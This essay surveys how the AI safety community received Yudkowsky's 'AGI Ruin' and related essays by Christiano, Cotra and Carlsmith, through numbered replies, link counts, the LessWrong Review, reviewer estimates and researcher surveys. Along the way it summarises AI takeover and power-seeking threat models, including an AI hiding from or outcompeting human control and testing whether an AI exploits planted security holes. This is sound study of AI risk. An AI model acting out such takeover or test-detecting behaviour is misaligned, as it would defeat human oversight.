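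In *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, Lawsen (2022), who isn't an alignment researcher, kept his reactions about as short as tweets. He mainly hoped to encourage other people to try the same exercise, so he included a blank template. He left out the last part of the list, on the state of the field, because he didn't think point-by-point answers to it would be productive.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team had done the exercise together a few days earlier, in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They rated each point from agree to disagree and added anonymous comments. They agreed most on nine points, disagreed most with four points, and were most divided over sixteen points. Among the points that matter most to Yudkowsky's conclusion, they largely accepted point 16, that training a system on an objective doesn't make it pursue that objective. They largely rejected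 point 6, on the need for a pivotal act, and were divided over point 21, that abilities carry over to new conditions better than alignment does. They stressed that they weren't speaking for DeepMind or for all of its safety researchers.

Other replies dispute only one argument. Alex Turner's comment under Christiano's reply disputes only point 19, about getting an AI to care about things in the world. Pope's essay on evolution is a longer example. Replies like these have room to develop an alternative theory, which a one-line reaction doesn't. But even a reader completely convinced by Turner's comment would still have 42 other points to consider.

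A summary can also work as a reply, since whoever writes it has to decide what the original means. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* mostly rearranges the list, while Mowshowitz tried to reconstruct the view behind it in ten claims, numbered M1 to M10. M7 is that most attempts to make AI safe end up making it more capable, and that the whole effort has so far done more harm than good. Mowshowitz thinks this follows from the list and is centrally important, though he notes that Yudkowsky doesn't explicitly say it there. Someone who reads only the ten claims could easily quote M7 as one of Yudkowsky's lethalities.

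The DeepMind team summarised each point in a sentence or two and apologised for inevitably misrepresenting some of them. All eight raters had read the original at some stage, but some looked only at the summaries when they gave their ratings. Lawsen used the same summaries as headings while answering Yudkowsky's own words, and in one place the summary doesn't match the original. Under point 26, he protests that nobody sensible plans to build a system, discover that it is misaligned, and then wait patiently for Facebook to build something else, but the summary above doesn't mention competitors. Lawsen warned readers that the comment made little sense without the original.

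The last form is the late reply. In September 2024, Noosphere89 turned a long comment into a post whose headings give the number of each lethality. In response to Lethality 3, the claim that people get only one critical try, Noosphere89 argues that developers could train an AI in a simulated world slightly different from ours, plant security holes there that don't exist in reality, and catch the AI if it tried to use one. This works only if the AI can't tell the simulation from the real world, which will be hard to ensure if models can already recognise some of their tests.

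Noosphere89 could support this idea by linking to an essay from May 2024, which didn't exist for anyone writing in the summer of 2022. But a late reply has to find readers after most people have finished arguing. The EA Forum copy of Noosphere89's post had a score of 16 and a comment from a bot that summarised it.

### What the numbering does

Numbering the claims in a post lets people settle one without reopening the others. In Disagreement 22, Christiano claimed that AI systems would probably make human contributions to alignment research obsolete before the systems understood the world at a superintelligent level. Shah commented that making human contributions obsolete was a high bar if taken literally. Christiano agreed that his claim was incorrect, because people would probably still have something to add while the systems were worse than them in many ways. This correction didn't affect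 his other 26 disagreements.

The argument over point 19 shows how people can keep dividing a claim until they find what they disagree about. In an earlier comment, Turner had split the point into three feats. A commenter, who considered each feat harder than the last, agreed that humans show the second is possible, then split the third into 3a and 3b and granted 3a as well. Turner took 3b to be the question of whether developers can choose which values a system learns.

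A numbered reply can also become a reference. Under point 3, two of the DeepMind respondents wrote "Mostly agree (misleading, see Paul's Disagreement #1)". Christiano's post was less than two months old, and they already expected readers to know it well enough to look up an item by number. Lawsen sent readers to Christiano and the DeepMind team for the views of "people who actually know what they're talking about", and copied the team's layout for his template.

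But numbering the points also makes each look separate from the others when it may not be. By point 12, Mowshowitz was answering "Yes, yes, we said that already". Lawsen called point 9 a restatement of point 7. One DeepMind respondent thought point 11 was an instance of point 7, and another thought point 21 resembled points 8 and 15. A count of how many of the 43 points somebody accepted would therefore include some ideas two or three times.

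Several of the DeepMind respondents disliked the pivotal act, which Yudkowsky introduces in point 6. They repeated the objection under points 7, 9, 11 and 30, so a single dispute affected the ratings of five points. Mowshowitz had complained that Yudkowsky doesn't map which points depend on which. With such a map, a critic could reject the pivotal act once and see which other points that affects.

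The DeepMind team found a bigger problem with their own ratings: people often agreed with a point as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much danger it implied. In point 14, Yudkowsky says that some problems might first appear in situations that are already dangerous. One respondent agreed but called the point "misleadingly true", because they thought researchers could create similar problems in advance and study them safely. The point was rated "mostly agree". The team concluded that they should have collected two scores for each point, one for whether it was true and one for what it implied about the risk.

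Agreement can also hide a lot of doubt. Lawsen was so often more than 50 percent confident of a claim, but far from certain, that he gave this position an abbreviation. Suppose a reader is 60 percent confident of each of the six points in the main chain of Yudkowsky's argument. The reader could honestly answer "agree" six times. If the points were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent. They aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be higher, but agreeing with each of the six points doesn't amount to agreeing with the conclusion.

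### Karma and links

Raemon's December 2023 pingback ranking lists each LessWrong post's karma, the number of posts that had linked to it, and the total karma of the linking posts. The table below adds two figures calculated from these.

| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Pingbacks per 100 karma | Total karma of linking posts | Average karma of a linking post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | 870 | 158 | 18 | 12,484 | 79 |
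| Christiano's reply to it | 862 | 27 | 3 | 1,836 | 68 |
| Cotra's essay | 367 | 83 | 23 | 5,123 | 62 |

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* has almost exactly as much karma as the original, but it has only 27 pingbacks (links from other posts), while *AGI Ruin* has nearly six times as many. Christiano posted only two weeks after Yudkowsky, so the difference in age can't explain much of this gap.

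High karma isn't necessary for a post to be linked often, either. Cotra's essay had less than half as much karma as Christiano's reply but three times as many links. Karma seems to measure how glad readers were to see a post, rather than how often later writers needed to link to it. A writer who wants to mention the pessimistic view has more need to link to Yudkowsky or Cotra than to a reply to them.

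At most 27 of the 158 posts that linked to *AGI Ruin* can also have linked to Christiano's reply, the most popular one. So at least 131 of them, or 83 percent, didn't link to it. Some came out before the reply existed, and others may have linked to a different critic or described the objections themselves. But anyone who found *AGI Ruin* through a link in a later post probably didn't see Christiano's reply linked beside it.

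Writers also seldom cited another popular reply, the DeepMind alignment team's opinions on *AGI Ruin*. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), a collection of the team's posts, lists it with 395 points and 37 comments. That is slightly more karma than Cotra's essay had in Raemon's table, but the reply isn't among the hundred most-linked posts of 2022.

The average karma of the linking posts is similar in all three rows, so the gap doesn't come from many obscure posts linking to Yudkowsky. The posts that cited *AGI Ruin* had, if anything, slightly higher average karma than those that cited Christiano's reply.

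There are several reasons not to read too much into the counts:

- Authors can link to themselves. Someone who writes a series of fifteen posts and links each later one to the first gives the first post fourteen pingbacks without anyone else having read it.
- Karma isn't a stable unit. The number of voters and the weight of their votes change, so 100 karma in one year may represent less enthusiasm than 100 karma in another. This is a minor problem for three posts from the same summer, but a serious one for comparing them with Christiano's essay of 2019.
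- The figures are for one forum. *AGI Ruin* is also on the EA Forum, which has its own pingbacks.
- Pingbacks record links from posts. Much of the argument about *AGI Ruin* is in comments, so Noosphere89's reply could add to the count only once it had become a post.

Link counts include links from critics. Lawsen, the DeepMind team and Christiano all linked to *AGI Ruin* to answer it, and each reply raised its standing in the rankings. Academic citations work the same way, so a paper can become highly cited because many people want to refute it. To find out how much of Yudkowsky's lead comes from his critics, someone would have to read the 158 posts and sort them.

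Raemon's table also predates Noosphere89's post, by nine months, and the 2025 argument around Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Older posts keep gaining links, and a reply that few people cited in its first eighteen months might still be useful later, for instance to historians of the debate. But Christiano's reply would have needed more than a hundred new links to match the number *AGI Ruin* already had.

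### The replies nobody posted

In the comments on Christiano's reply, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research said they had already written their own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, but privately. Yudkowsky responded, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did it first. He suspected the same thing had happened among pessimists, whose tone he thought had changed quickly after he became the first to say that everybody was dead.

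The student took the question seriously and gave six reasons, in order of importance:

1. Turning private notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work.
2. The student had no name in the field and feared looking like a self-important newcomer, which could hurt someone who was just changing careers.
3. Somebody better known would probably write a better rebuttal, as Christiano then did.
4. Posting one's thoughts causes anxiety, since they might be stupid or nobody might take them seriously.
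5. *AGI Ruin* had made the student angry, and the anger might have shown.
6. The student was going to teach a course at Harvard on a subject close to Yudkowsky's work, and had thought of inviting him to give a guest lecture.

The student said the last reason was about 1 percent of the hesitation and included it because it was funny. The first reason, effort, would have been an obstacle even on the friendliest forum. But the second, fourth and fifth reasons involve how other people would react, and the third also depends on reputation, since the student expected an established person to do better.

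Other people in the discussion had stayed silent for different reasons. One hadn't written up any disagreements because Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about values seemed mistaken, so a point-by-point answer wouldn't help much. A numbered list is easier to answer for people who accept its terms and reject some of its claims than for people who reject the terms. Turner was holding back a document about his own theory of how values form. Perhaps ten people had understood the theory, and he worried that others would dismiss it for good if they first met it in a confusing form.

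Mowshowitz almost didn't reply either. He doesn't work on AI safety and was afraid of making stupid errors and wasting people's time. He changed his mind after anonymous sponsors paid him to write the post, which very few critics can expect. He took the payment as evidence that the post was worth writing.

Some commenters blamed Yudkowsky. One said that when a respected leader writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone's work is, most people conclude that they should keep quiet, even if they think they have a solution. Another said that people who disagree with famous users have to meet a higher standard before anyone listens, and included Turner among the famous users. A third, a self-described layperson, said they would never post their questions on LessWrong, because even if Yudkowsky didn't put them down, someone who had learned from his example would.

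Yudkowsky answered that fear of him alone couldn't explain why someone would write out a list of disagreements and then hide it, so they must expect trouble from others too. One commenter, who didn't find him intimidating, said his bluntness made him the first person they would want to judge their plans, because he obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive. Turner recommended ignoring what Yudkowsky might think of you and asking only whether his claims are correct, though he conceded that this doesn't solve the social problem.

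The scores support both sides a little. Readers clearly didn't mark Christiano down for disagreeing. But Lawsen's post got 27 karma and no comments, while the DeepMind team's post, published five days earlier in almost the same format, got 395 karma. The gap could be because newcomers struggle to get a hearing, or because readers prefer the opinions of eight specialists to those of someone who says he isn't one, so the comparison doesn't show that reputation alone made the difference.

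Published replies don't reliably show how many readers agree with an essay, because many readers never write one. Suppose 60 readers disagree with an essay and 40 agree. If one in twenty of the critics and one in four of the supporters write a post, there will be three critical posts and ten favourable ones. The bias could also run the other way, since people who agree with an essay often have nothing to add and can just upvote it.

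The comment that prompted Yudkowsky's question also compared the student's list with Christiano's. The two lists shared eleven points, including the objections to the single critical try and to the pivotal act, and the student's had three more that Christiano's did not. One was that companies may have to solve some alignment problems just to sell their products, because nobody will buy, for example, a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Another was that no other science requires its researchers to have discovered the problem for themselves, and that nobody expects this of people who work on climate change.

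The student wrote the list before seeing Christiano's, so the eleven points the lists share show that two people reached the same objections independently. That is better evidence than a second critic repeating the first, and someone who wrote a list after reading Christiano's couldn't provide it, however sincerely they agreed with him. If the student had never mentioned the list, readers would have missed this evidence as well as the three extra arguments.

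A commenter recommended a book on avoiding disasters, which advises managers to schedule regular conversations so that junior staff don't have to take the initiative when something worries them. The book warns against anonymous surveys because they suggest that speaking openly is unsafe. The commenter thought the surveys might be worthwhile anyway in a community where critics already feared retaliation.

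The DeepMind team's format is a compromise of this kind. The team identified itself but didn't say which member held which opinion, and it sorted the ratings in each row so that nobody could follow one person from point to point. A junior researcher could therefore disagree with Yudkowsky, or with a senior colleague, without worrying about their reputation. But readers can't tell whether the person who rejected the pivotal act also thought interpretability would work, so they can't reconstruct anybody's overall view or ask that person to defend it.

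## Votes, written reviews and course lists in place of peer review

LessWrong's yearly Review shows which older posts the site's users still value, while links and replies show how other writers used an essay. The first Review began in November 2019 and covered posts from 2018.

### How the LessWrong Review works

Each Review covers the posts of the previous calendar year. The delay is meant to let hype fade and flaws surface before people vote. *What failure looks like* was 22 months old when its result came out, and *AGI Ruin* was 20 months old. So many posts had linked to *AGI Ruin* by then that the vote came far too late to affect whether people would use it.

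The process takes about two months:

1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs two positive votes to go further.
2. For four weeks, users write reviews, which are special comments assessing a post. A post that nobody reviews drops out.
3. For two weeks, users vote on the posts that are left. The voting page shows them the reviews.
4. LessWrong publishes the ranking and displays the top 50 on a "Best of LessWrong" page. In earlier years it used the results to choose essays for printed books.

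In the final vote, each user has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 means that a post was good, 4 means that it was important, and 9 means that it was extremely important. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement that opened the latest round in December 2025, lists what each vote costs:

| Strength of vote | Cost in points | Votes that 500 points buy | Their combined strength |
|---|---|---|---|
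| 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 9 | 45 | 11 | 99 |

These point totals fit the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n, so each extra unit of strength takes one more point than the unit before it. Strong votes therefore give less strength per point, and users have reason to save them for the posts that matter most. If users exceed their point budget, LessWrong scales all their votes down.

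One commenter thought 500 points was too many, because only very active users could spend them all. A voter who had read twenty of the posts and thought five were extremely important, five important and ten good would spend 225 + 50 + 10 = 285 points, and could use the rest only by exaggerating. Someone who had read a hundred posts would have more influence on the result.

The rules favour established users in other ways too. Only people who had registered before 2021 could vote on posts from 2022, so anyone who joined the site because of *AGI Ruin* could not vote on it. In the two latest rounds, LessWrong has weighted each vote according to the user's karma.

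Voters can give an essay any of the three strengths without believing it is true. For example, a voter who thinks an essay is mistaken but changed how people argue can honestly give it a 9. In January 2021 a user posted separate polls on how much readers believed 26 claims from the 2019 posts, which the votes had not measured.

### How the essays did

*What failure looks like* came first in the *2019 Review*, ahead of the inner alignment paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. That ranking counts only the votes of the 61 users with at least 1,000 karma, out of 88 voters in all. They had 116 posts to choose from. Far more people voted than would referee a journal paper, but they could rely on their memories of reading the posts two years earlier.

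Ben Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) covers a year with many more posts. Users published 5,330 posts in 2022 and nominated 579 of them. Of these, 363 got enough votes to reach the review stage, and 168 received a review and reached the final vote.

*AGI Ruin* came first among these, as it had in the preliminary vote. *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, another very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky, came second, and Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* came third. Cotra's essay came tenth and Grace's counterarguments eighteenth.

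Voters gave top places to essays from both sides. A reader can't consistently agree with both *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply but can think both are important, and the result suggests that many people did. Alex Turner, another critic of Yudkowsky, came fifth with *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Christiano's reply finished seven places above Cotra's essay in the vote, although later writers linked to her essay much more often. Evidently, a reply can change how people read the original even if they don't cite the reply.

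Other replies ranked much lower. Mowshowitz's response to the list came 113th and the DeepMind team's opinions came 116th, though both were still in the top 3 percent of everything published that year. Unlike Christiano's reply, both are point-by-point answers, which readers might find very useful while everyone is arguing about a list but have little reason to return to later. Two posts are not enough to establish this, and Christiano's reputation may have helped him.

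The DeepMind post is also the clearest example of Review votes diverging from karma. It had slightly more karma than Cotra's essay but finished 106 places lower. The 2019 Review's organisers reported that karma and votes had shown little correlation in the first two rounds. They regarded this as an important check, because a vote that just reproduced the karma ranking wouldn't be worth the effort.

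The two measures are still not independent. In *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a commenter guessed that people vote for posts they have read, and that they are more likely to have read high-karma posts because those stay visible longer. In the 2022 vote, *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply both had very high karma and finished in the top three. They may have deserved both the karma and the ranking, but an excellent post that few people had seen would have had trouble winning even if every reader gave it a 9.

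### What the written reviews can do

The reviews are supposed to make voters better informed. According to *The LessWrong 2022 review review phase*, *Simulators*, an essay about how to understand language models, placed third in the preliminary vote, and Grace's counterarguments placed twelfth. After a month of reviews and a second vote, *Simulators* had fallen to fifteenth and Grace's counterarguments to eighteenth, while the top two had kept their places. Some voters may have changed their minds after reading the reviews, but more people may also have voted the second time.

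Users wrote 227 reviews in that round, or about 1.4 for each post in the final vote. LessWrong awarded prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 of them. One prize went to Vika, a member of the DeepMind team, for reviewing the team's own post on *AGI Ruin*. Journals would not let authors review their own work, though authors often know best what has happened since they wrote it.

LessWrong tells reviewers that calling a post great or overrated isn't very useful. It prefers reports that someone sent the post to about seven people and it helped them understand something, or that the post causes a specific misunderstanding. For example, a useful review of *What failure looks like* could warn readers that Part I isn't about simple tools. A report that an essay helped people understand something is evidence that it is good for teaching, which it could be even if its argument were wrong.

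RobertM, who wrote *Are we full of bullshit?*, describes himself as one of the LessWrong team members more sceptical of the Review. He still thinks it is probably worth people's time, because the forum deals with questions that experiments rarely settle. Researchers can repeat a machine learning experiment fairly easily, but he says it is unclear how much they can learn from the result about whether AI will kill everyone. If a popular idea was wrong, he wants people to ask whether they could have caught the mistake when the idea first appeared.

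A commenter under his announcement argued that the Review is badly designed for this. People testing a rule tend to look for examples that fit it when they should look for examples that would break it, and the commenter thought that searching for the best posts repeats this mistake. The commenter suggested an "anti-review" to find posts that were widely loved but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused, though they expected its social consequences to be even worse.

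Someone replied that you could already find such posts by looking for ones with high karma and a poor result in the Review. The DeepMind team's post has both, but its low ranking doesn't suggest that any of its opinions were false. The difference between the two scores can show that interest in a post faded, but not the reason.

The rules also discourage critics. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, and a hostile review counts. If you think an unreviewed post is bad, the best way to keep it out of the vote is not to review it. A review can also put the post back on the front page, where its supporters may see it and vote for it. This disincentive would hardly affect *AGI Ruin*, which was never likely to go without a review, but it might affect less famous posts. One user proposed that reviews marked as critical shouldn't count towards the requirement.

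Some people with strong opinions about a post don't write a review. After the 2019 vote, a commenter was sad to see *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post about building AI that doesn't reason about people, ranked so low, and considered it one of the five or so most important posts for AI safety in five years. A colleague of one of its authors admitted to staying silent during the review stage. The colleague wasn't an alignment researcher, had little time, and felt it was somewhat uncouth to write a review that just asked for more votes.

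The exchange that followed resembled a good referee report and an author's response. A critic went through the post's arguments one by one and found most of them weak. One of the authors then realised that the post had "probably failed to communicate my true reason" and explained that reason, but the vote was already over.

Organisers were still short of this kind of criticism in January 2026. *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* extended the review stage in the hope of more detailed assessments, especially critical ones, of the posts most likely to win. Ideally, it said, authors would correct notable errors as a result of the Review. Some have revised their work voluntarily. Turner, for example, posted a rewrite of one of his posts during the 2019 Review. But authors and critics often disagree about what counts as an error, and nobody can require an author to make changes.

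LessWrong's solution is to show the disagreement. If a review has at least 10 karma, the site can display a line from it wherever it features the post. A leading post about AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, now appears with an objection by John Wentworth, so readers who only skim can see it. This partly solves the problem Carl Shulman faced in 2019, when his correction to Christiano's essay ended up deep in a comment thread. But it works only on LessWrong's pages, so someone who reads about an essay in a newspaper still won't see the objection.

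### The latest vote

Participation has grown since the *2018 Review*, in which 59 of 430 eligible users voted. In the latest completed vote, on the posts of 2024, 363 users voted and 94 wrote reviews. Users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts, and 196 finished with at least one review and a positive score. LessWrong published the results in February 2026.

Of these voters, 228 voted on five posts or fewer and 135 voted on six or more. The winner, Joe Carlsmith, had six posts in the top 50. The three main essays were ineligible because none of them dates from 2024.

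Zack Davis attracted more disagreement than any other reviewer, but the organiser who announced the results said that at least one of Davis's reviews had influenced the organiser's own vote. This slightly supports letting people see unpopular reviews before they vote.

No vote is open in October 2026. The last six Reviews all began in the first five days of December, so the next should start in about two months and cover posts from 2025. MIRI's *The Problem*, which appeared on LessWrong in August 2025, will then be eligible. It was written for the general public, and voters may well prefer more technical posts even if it serves its purpose better than they serve theirs.

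### The published reviews of Carlsmith's report

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI among policy reports, separately from academic papers. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review the draft and published their comments with their permission. An economist also reviewed it but preferred not to have the comments published in this form.

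Reviewers answered a set of questions and gave their own probability for each of the report's six premises. Open Philanthropy told them that short answers were fine, that Carlsmith would see what they wrote so he could improve the next version, and that they could send any private remarks by email. These are the twelve reviewers' overall estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2070, with one objection from each:

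| Reviewer | Estimate | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | Society would respond badly even to clear warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | There may be no suitable warnings |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | The report should ask what it would take to succeed |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | It should say more about the balance between aligned and misaligned AI |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | It makes decisions about using AI look too rational |
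| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | People may avoid the most serious failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Building such systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early warnings will help people correct mistakes |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Other AI systems will help keep a dangerous one in check |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy in practice to train systems not to seek power |
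| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Human misuse and misaligned AI are connected |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | The report doesn't give enough reason to expect power-seeking |

The median estimate is between 2 and 3.5 percent, fairly close to Carlsmith's original 5 percent, but the highest is almost four million times the lowest, so an average would mean very little. The answers on each premise are more useful because they show where people disagree. Thorstad gave premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, 0.1 percent, and premise 5, on humanity permanently losing power, 0.5 percent. Carlsmith had given each 40 percent. These two differences alone make Thorstad's total 32,000 times smaller than it would be with Carlsmith's figures.

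Aschenbrenner's total was about a tenth of Carlsmith's, although he gave the same figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. He gave lower probabilities to powerful AI by 2070 (25 percent against Carlsmith's 65), to a serious failure growing until people lost control (20 against 40), and to such a loss being a catastrophe (50 against 95). A single low score would have suggested that he thought alignment was easy, which he didn't.

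Some reviewers objected to the questions. Soares and Kokotajlo worried that splitting the risk into stages would make it look too small, and Soares combined several premises instead of answering them all separately. Kokotajlo answered each question, but his six answers multiply to 44 percent, compared with the 65 percent he gave overall. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 people with strong forecasting records, and the survey included an extra question about this problem.

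The reviews also contain substantive arguments. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, compares a dangerous AI to China and Amazon, which he considers powerful and out of line with what people in general want. He thinks other countries, competitors and laws mostly keep them in check, and he expects the same with AI because a dangerous system would appear in a world full of other advanced systems.

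Carlsmith replied in the same document that humans also compete with each other and keep each other in check, but have still left chimpanzees with very little power. He imagined several AI systems, each trying to increase clicks on a different website. They might be so evenly matched that none could defeat the others, while people could no longer compete with any of them.

Aschenbrenner also thought people could stop a dangerous system by controlling the chips it needs, for example by sending the US Navy to intercept shipments or firing missiles at the datacentres. Carlsmith replied that training a system uses more computing power than running it, so it might be a serious threat with only a small share of the world's chips. It might also hide, or persuade people to give it what it needs.

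Neither Carlsmith nor Aschenbrenner conceded the main point. Carlsmith thought that advantages such as better cyber-defence would give people some extra time at best unless they learned to align the most powerful systems, while Aschenbrenner expected those advantages to help much more. But readers can follow both sides in one document, which few journals offer.

Carlsmith raised his estimate in 2022, although seven of the twelve reviewers had put the risk below his original 5 percent. The version of the report he posted in August 2024 fixed a link and a typo and added links to a short version and to the reviews, but did not rewrite the argument. The reviews may have influenced his thinking, but their clearest effect was to give readers a convenient set of objections.

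### How the reviews compare

| | LessWrong Review | Reviews of Carlsmith's report | Typical journal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | One to two years after publication | After Carlsmith made the draft public | Before publication |
| Who picks the reviewers | They volunteer | The author's employer | An editor |
| Anonymity | Signed reviews, often under pseudonyms, and anonymous votes | Ten named reviewers and two anonymous ones | Usually anonymous to the author |
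| Power to force changes | None | None | The editor can refuse to publish |

Open Philanthropy had an obvious conflict of interest, since it employed the author and chose the reviewers. But the range of estimates makes it hard to argue that it picked only sympathetic reviewers. It also made sure that several experts read the whole report, which the LessWrong Review can't guarantee for any post.

The forum's great advantage is that its reviewers have hindsight. Reviewers in the winter of 2020 could see that many people had misunderstood Part I of *What failure looks like*, which no referee could have known in early 2019. But the misunderstanding had already spread by the time they reviewed it.

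### From the forum to the course list

People also encounter these essays in courses. BlueDot Impact, which teaches people about AI safety, has a podcast of resources from its AI Safety Fundamentals courses, and one episode is a reading of *AGI Ruin*. The recording came from the LessWrong Curated Podcast, so LessWrong had already selected the essay for its own listeners.

A course can include a text because it is right, because it is influential, or because students need something to argue with. Yudkowsky didn't write his essay for beginners, so it makes most sense in a course as an example of what the most pessimistic people in the field believe.

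Students who listen to the recording hear Yudkowsky's case without the comments under the post or any critical review that LessWrong displays beside it. A teacher who wants them to hear Christiano's side therefore has to assign his reply as well.

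## Surveys and reading tests of who accepts the essays

A voter in the LessWrong Review can call an essay important without believing it, and a teacher can assign one for students to argue with, so votes and reading lists don't show who accepts the arguments. People have run a few small surveys to find out, some among alignment specialists and some among machine learning researchers who may never have read LessWrong.

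### Eight specialists and 43 points

The most detailed answers come from eight members of DeepMind's alignment team, who rated every point of Yudkowsky's list in August 2022. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports which points they agreed with most, disagreed with most and were most divided over. The other 14 fell in between.

| Part of the list | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most divided |
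|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy (1–9) | 1, 2, 8 | 6 | 4, 5, 7, 9 |
| From safe to dangerous conditions (10–15) | 14 | – | 13, 15 |
| Outer and inner alignment (16–24) | 16, 18, 23 | 24 | 17, 21, 22 |
| Interpretability (25–33) | 28 | – | 30, 32, 33 |
| Other schemes (34–36) | 36 | – | 35 |
| The field of AI safety (37–43) | – | 39, 42 | 38, 41, 43 |

The first column includes some alarming claims that the team largely agreed with: that AI won't stop at the human level (1), that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2), that a system's abilities will extend to tasks nobody wanted it to do (8), and that accepting correction doesn't come naturally to a system that plans to achieve goals (23). Someone who saw only this column might think the eight team members mostly agreed with Yudkowsky.

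The team rejected much of what he says about people. They didn't think that researchers must be able to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress (39), or that a world that survives needs the kind of plan he seems to have in mind (42). He says in point 24 that people confuse building an AI that pursues humanity's ideal wishes with building one that accepts correction, but the team didn't see much of this confusion around them. They were working on the second approach and thought its difficulties might be surmountable.

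On point 6, the team agreed that someone has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a small group has to do it in a single act. One member argued instead that a tiny group of people will want to build a tremendously ambitious AGI and most of the world would rather they didn't, so the job is to help the majority get its way.

Members sometimes agreed with a point without accepting how much danger it implied. Point 26 is that catching one system planning to kill you doesn't by itself let you build a stronger one that isn't. All four members who commented on it chose "mostly agree", but one said that such a discovery would massively change the conversation about AI risk, at AI labs and around the world. Another hoped to use interpretability during training to avoid producing such a system.

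Adding up the ratings would make the team look more pessimistic than it was, because a rating shows whether a member thought a point was true but not how much they thought it should worry people. For example, if each of the four had given point 26 a 4 out of 5 for truth and a 1 for worry, the single rating would keep only the 4. The same problem affects point 1, where one member agreed that there is nothing special about the human level but didn't expect AI to leap past it.

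Victoria Krakovna (Vika on LessWrong), who ran the exercise, reviewed it for the site's vote on the posts of 2022. She hadn't rerun the survey, but she expected the overall pattern to still hold for the team or to have shifted somewhat towards disagreement. She had become more optimistic about global cooperation. The models of the time also seemed to her to pursue goals surprisingly little for their level of ability. Their skill at deception seemed to lag a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research, though she said this gap could change.

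Krakovna had hoped that other groups would rate the list too. A few people asked her for the template, but as far as she could tell no group went ahead. Ratings from other groups would have been an easy way to learn whether the eight colleagues are typical. They work at one company, where they hear the same talks and read the same drafts. They had also chosen to work at a company that builds advanced AI, which people who fully accept Yudkowsky's list may be reluctant to do.

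### Christiano's essay as a survey option

A larger survey had already used the two parts of *What failure looks like* as answer options. In August 2020, 17 months after the essay appeared, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible. Two of the scenarios were called Part 1 and Part 2 of "What failure looks like", with a sentence of description. The others were a single hostile superintelligence, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

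The organisers wanted to know which scenarios the experts believed, because most accounts of the newer ones were informal posts, less detailed than a book and less rigorous than a peer-reviewed paper. The median answers for the five scenarios all fell between 10 and 12.5 percent. The figure for "other scenarios" was 20 percent, although most of those that respondents described had no public write-up.

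Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person put the probability at 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave at least three of the options 10 percent or less. Their median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for complete certainty.

Christiano's essay was evidently familiar enough to serve as a label in the survey, but two people who both answered 10 percent may have been imagining quite different futures. The survey described Part I as a permanent loss of "some influence", whereas Christiano expected a robot takeover fairly soon after the events it describes. Many readers also thought that Part I was about simple tools. The organisers regretted naming the superintelligence scenario after Bostrom's book, since the book describes many scenarios and they had used the one they thought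 most people remembered.

The answers also don't show how worried the respondents were. Suppose two researchers both attribute 20 percent of the risk of an AI catastrophe to Part 2. If one thinks a catastrophe is 50 percent likely and the other thinks it is 1 percent likely, the first gives Part 2 a 10 percent chance of happening and the second gives it a 0.2 percent chance.

The median respondent gave a combined 50 percent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. So even people who worked on AI risk typically attributed only about half of the danger to the kind of disaster that the famous texts describe. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, though some may just have come to think that something else would go wrong first.

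### Seventeen conversations

Interviews can show the reasons for survey answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), written for the research organisation FAR AI, reports on 17 interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common story of how a disaster might happen. Seven interviewees accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it.

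The other eight people weren't necessarily undecided. The conversations didn't all cover the same topics, so a count of seven means that at least seven people held the view and thought it worth bringing up. It would be a mistake to report that only 41 percent of safety experts believe in AI takeover, or to leave out the eight who didn't mention it and report 78 percent.

Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, said it relied on machines that misread requests like a genie in a fairy tale. He pointed out that a language model usually understands what you mean when you ask for a short program in a few words. He could imagine an AI taking over because a human told it to, but not because it had misunderstood its instructions. His objection is weaker against Cotra's version, in which the AI understands people perfectly well.

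Others worried more about slower kinds of damage. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5 percent. Gillian Hadfield described a world in which banks and courts rely on AI systems that don't follow the rules, and people lose trust in these institutions until the economy collapses as it might after a bank run.

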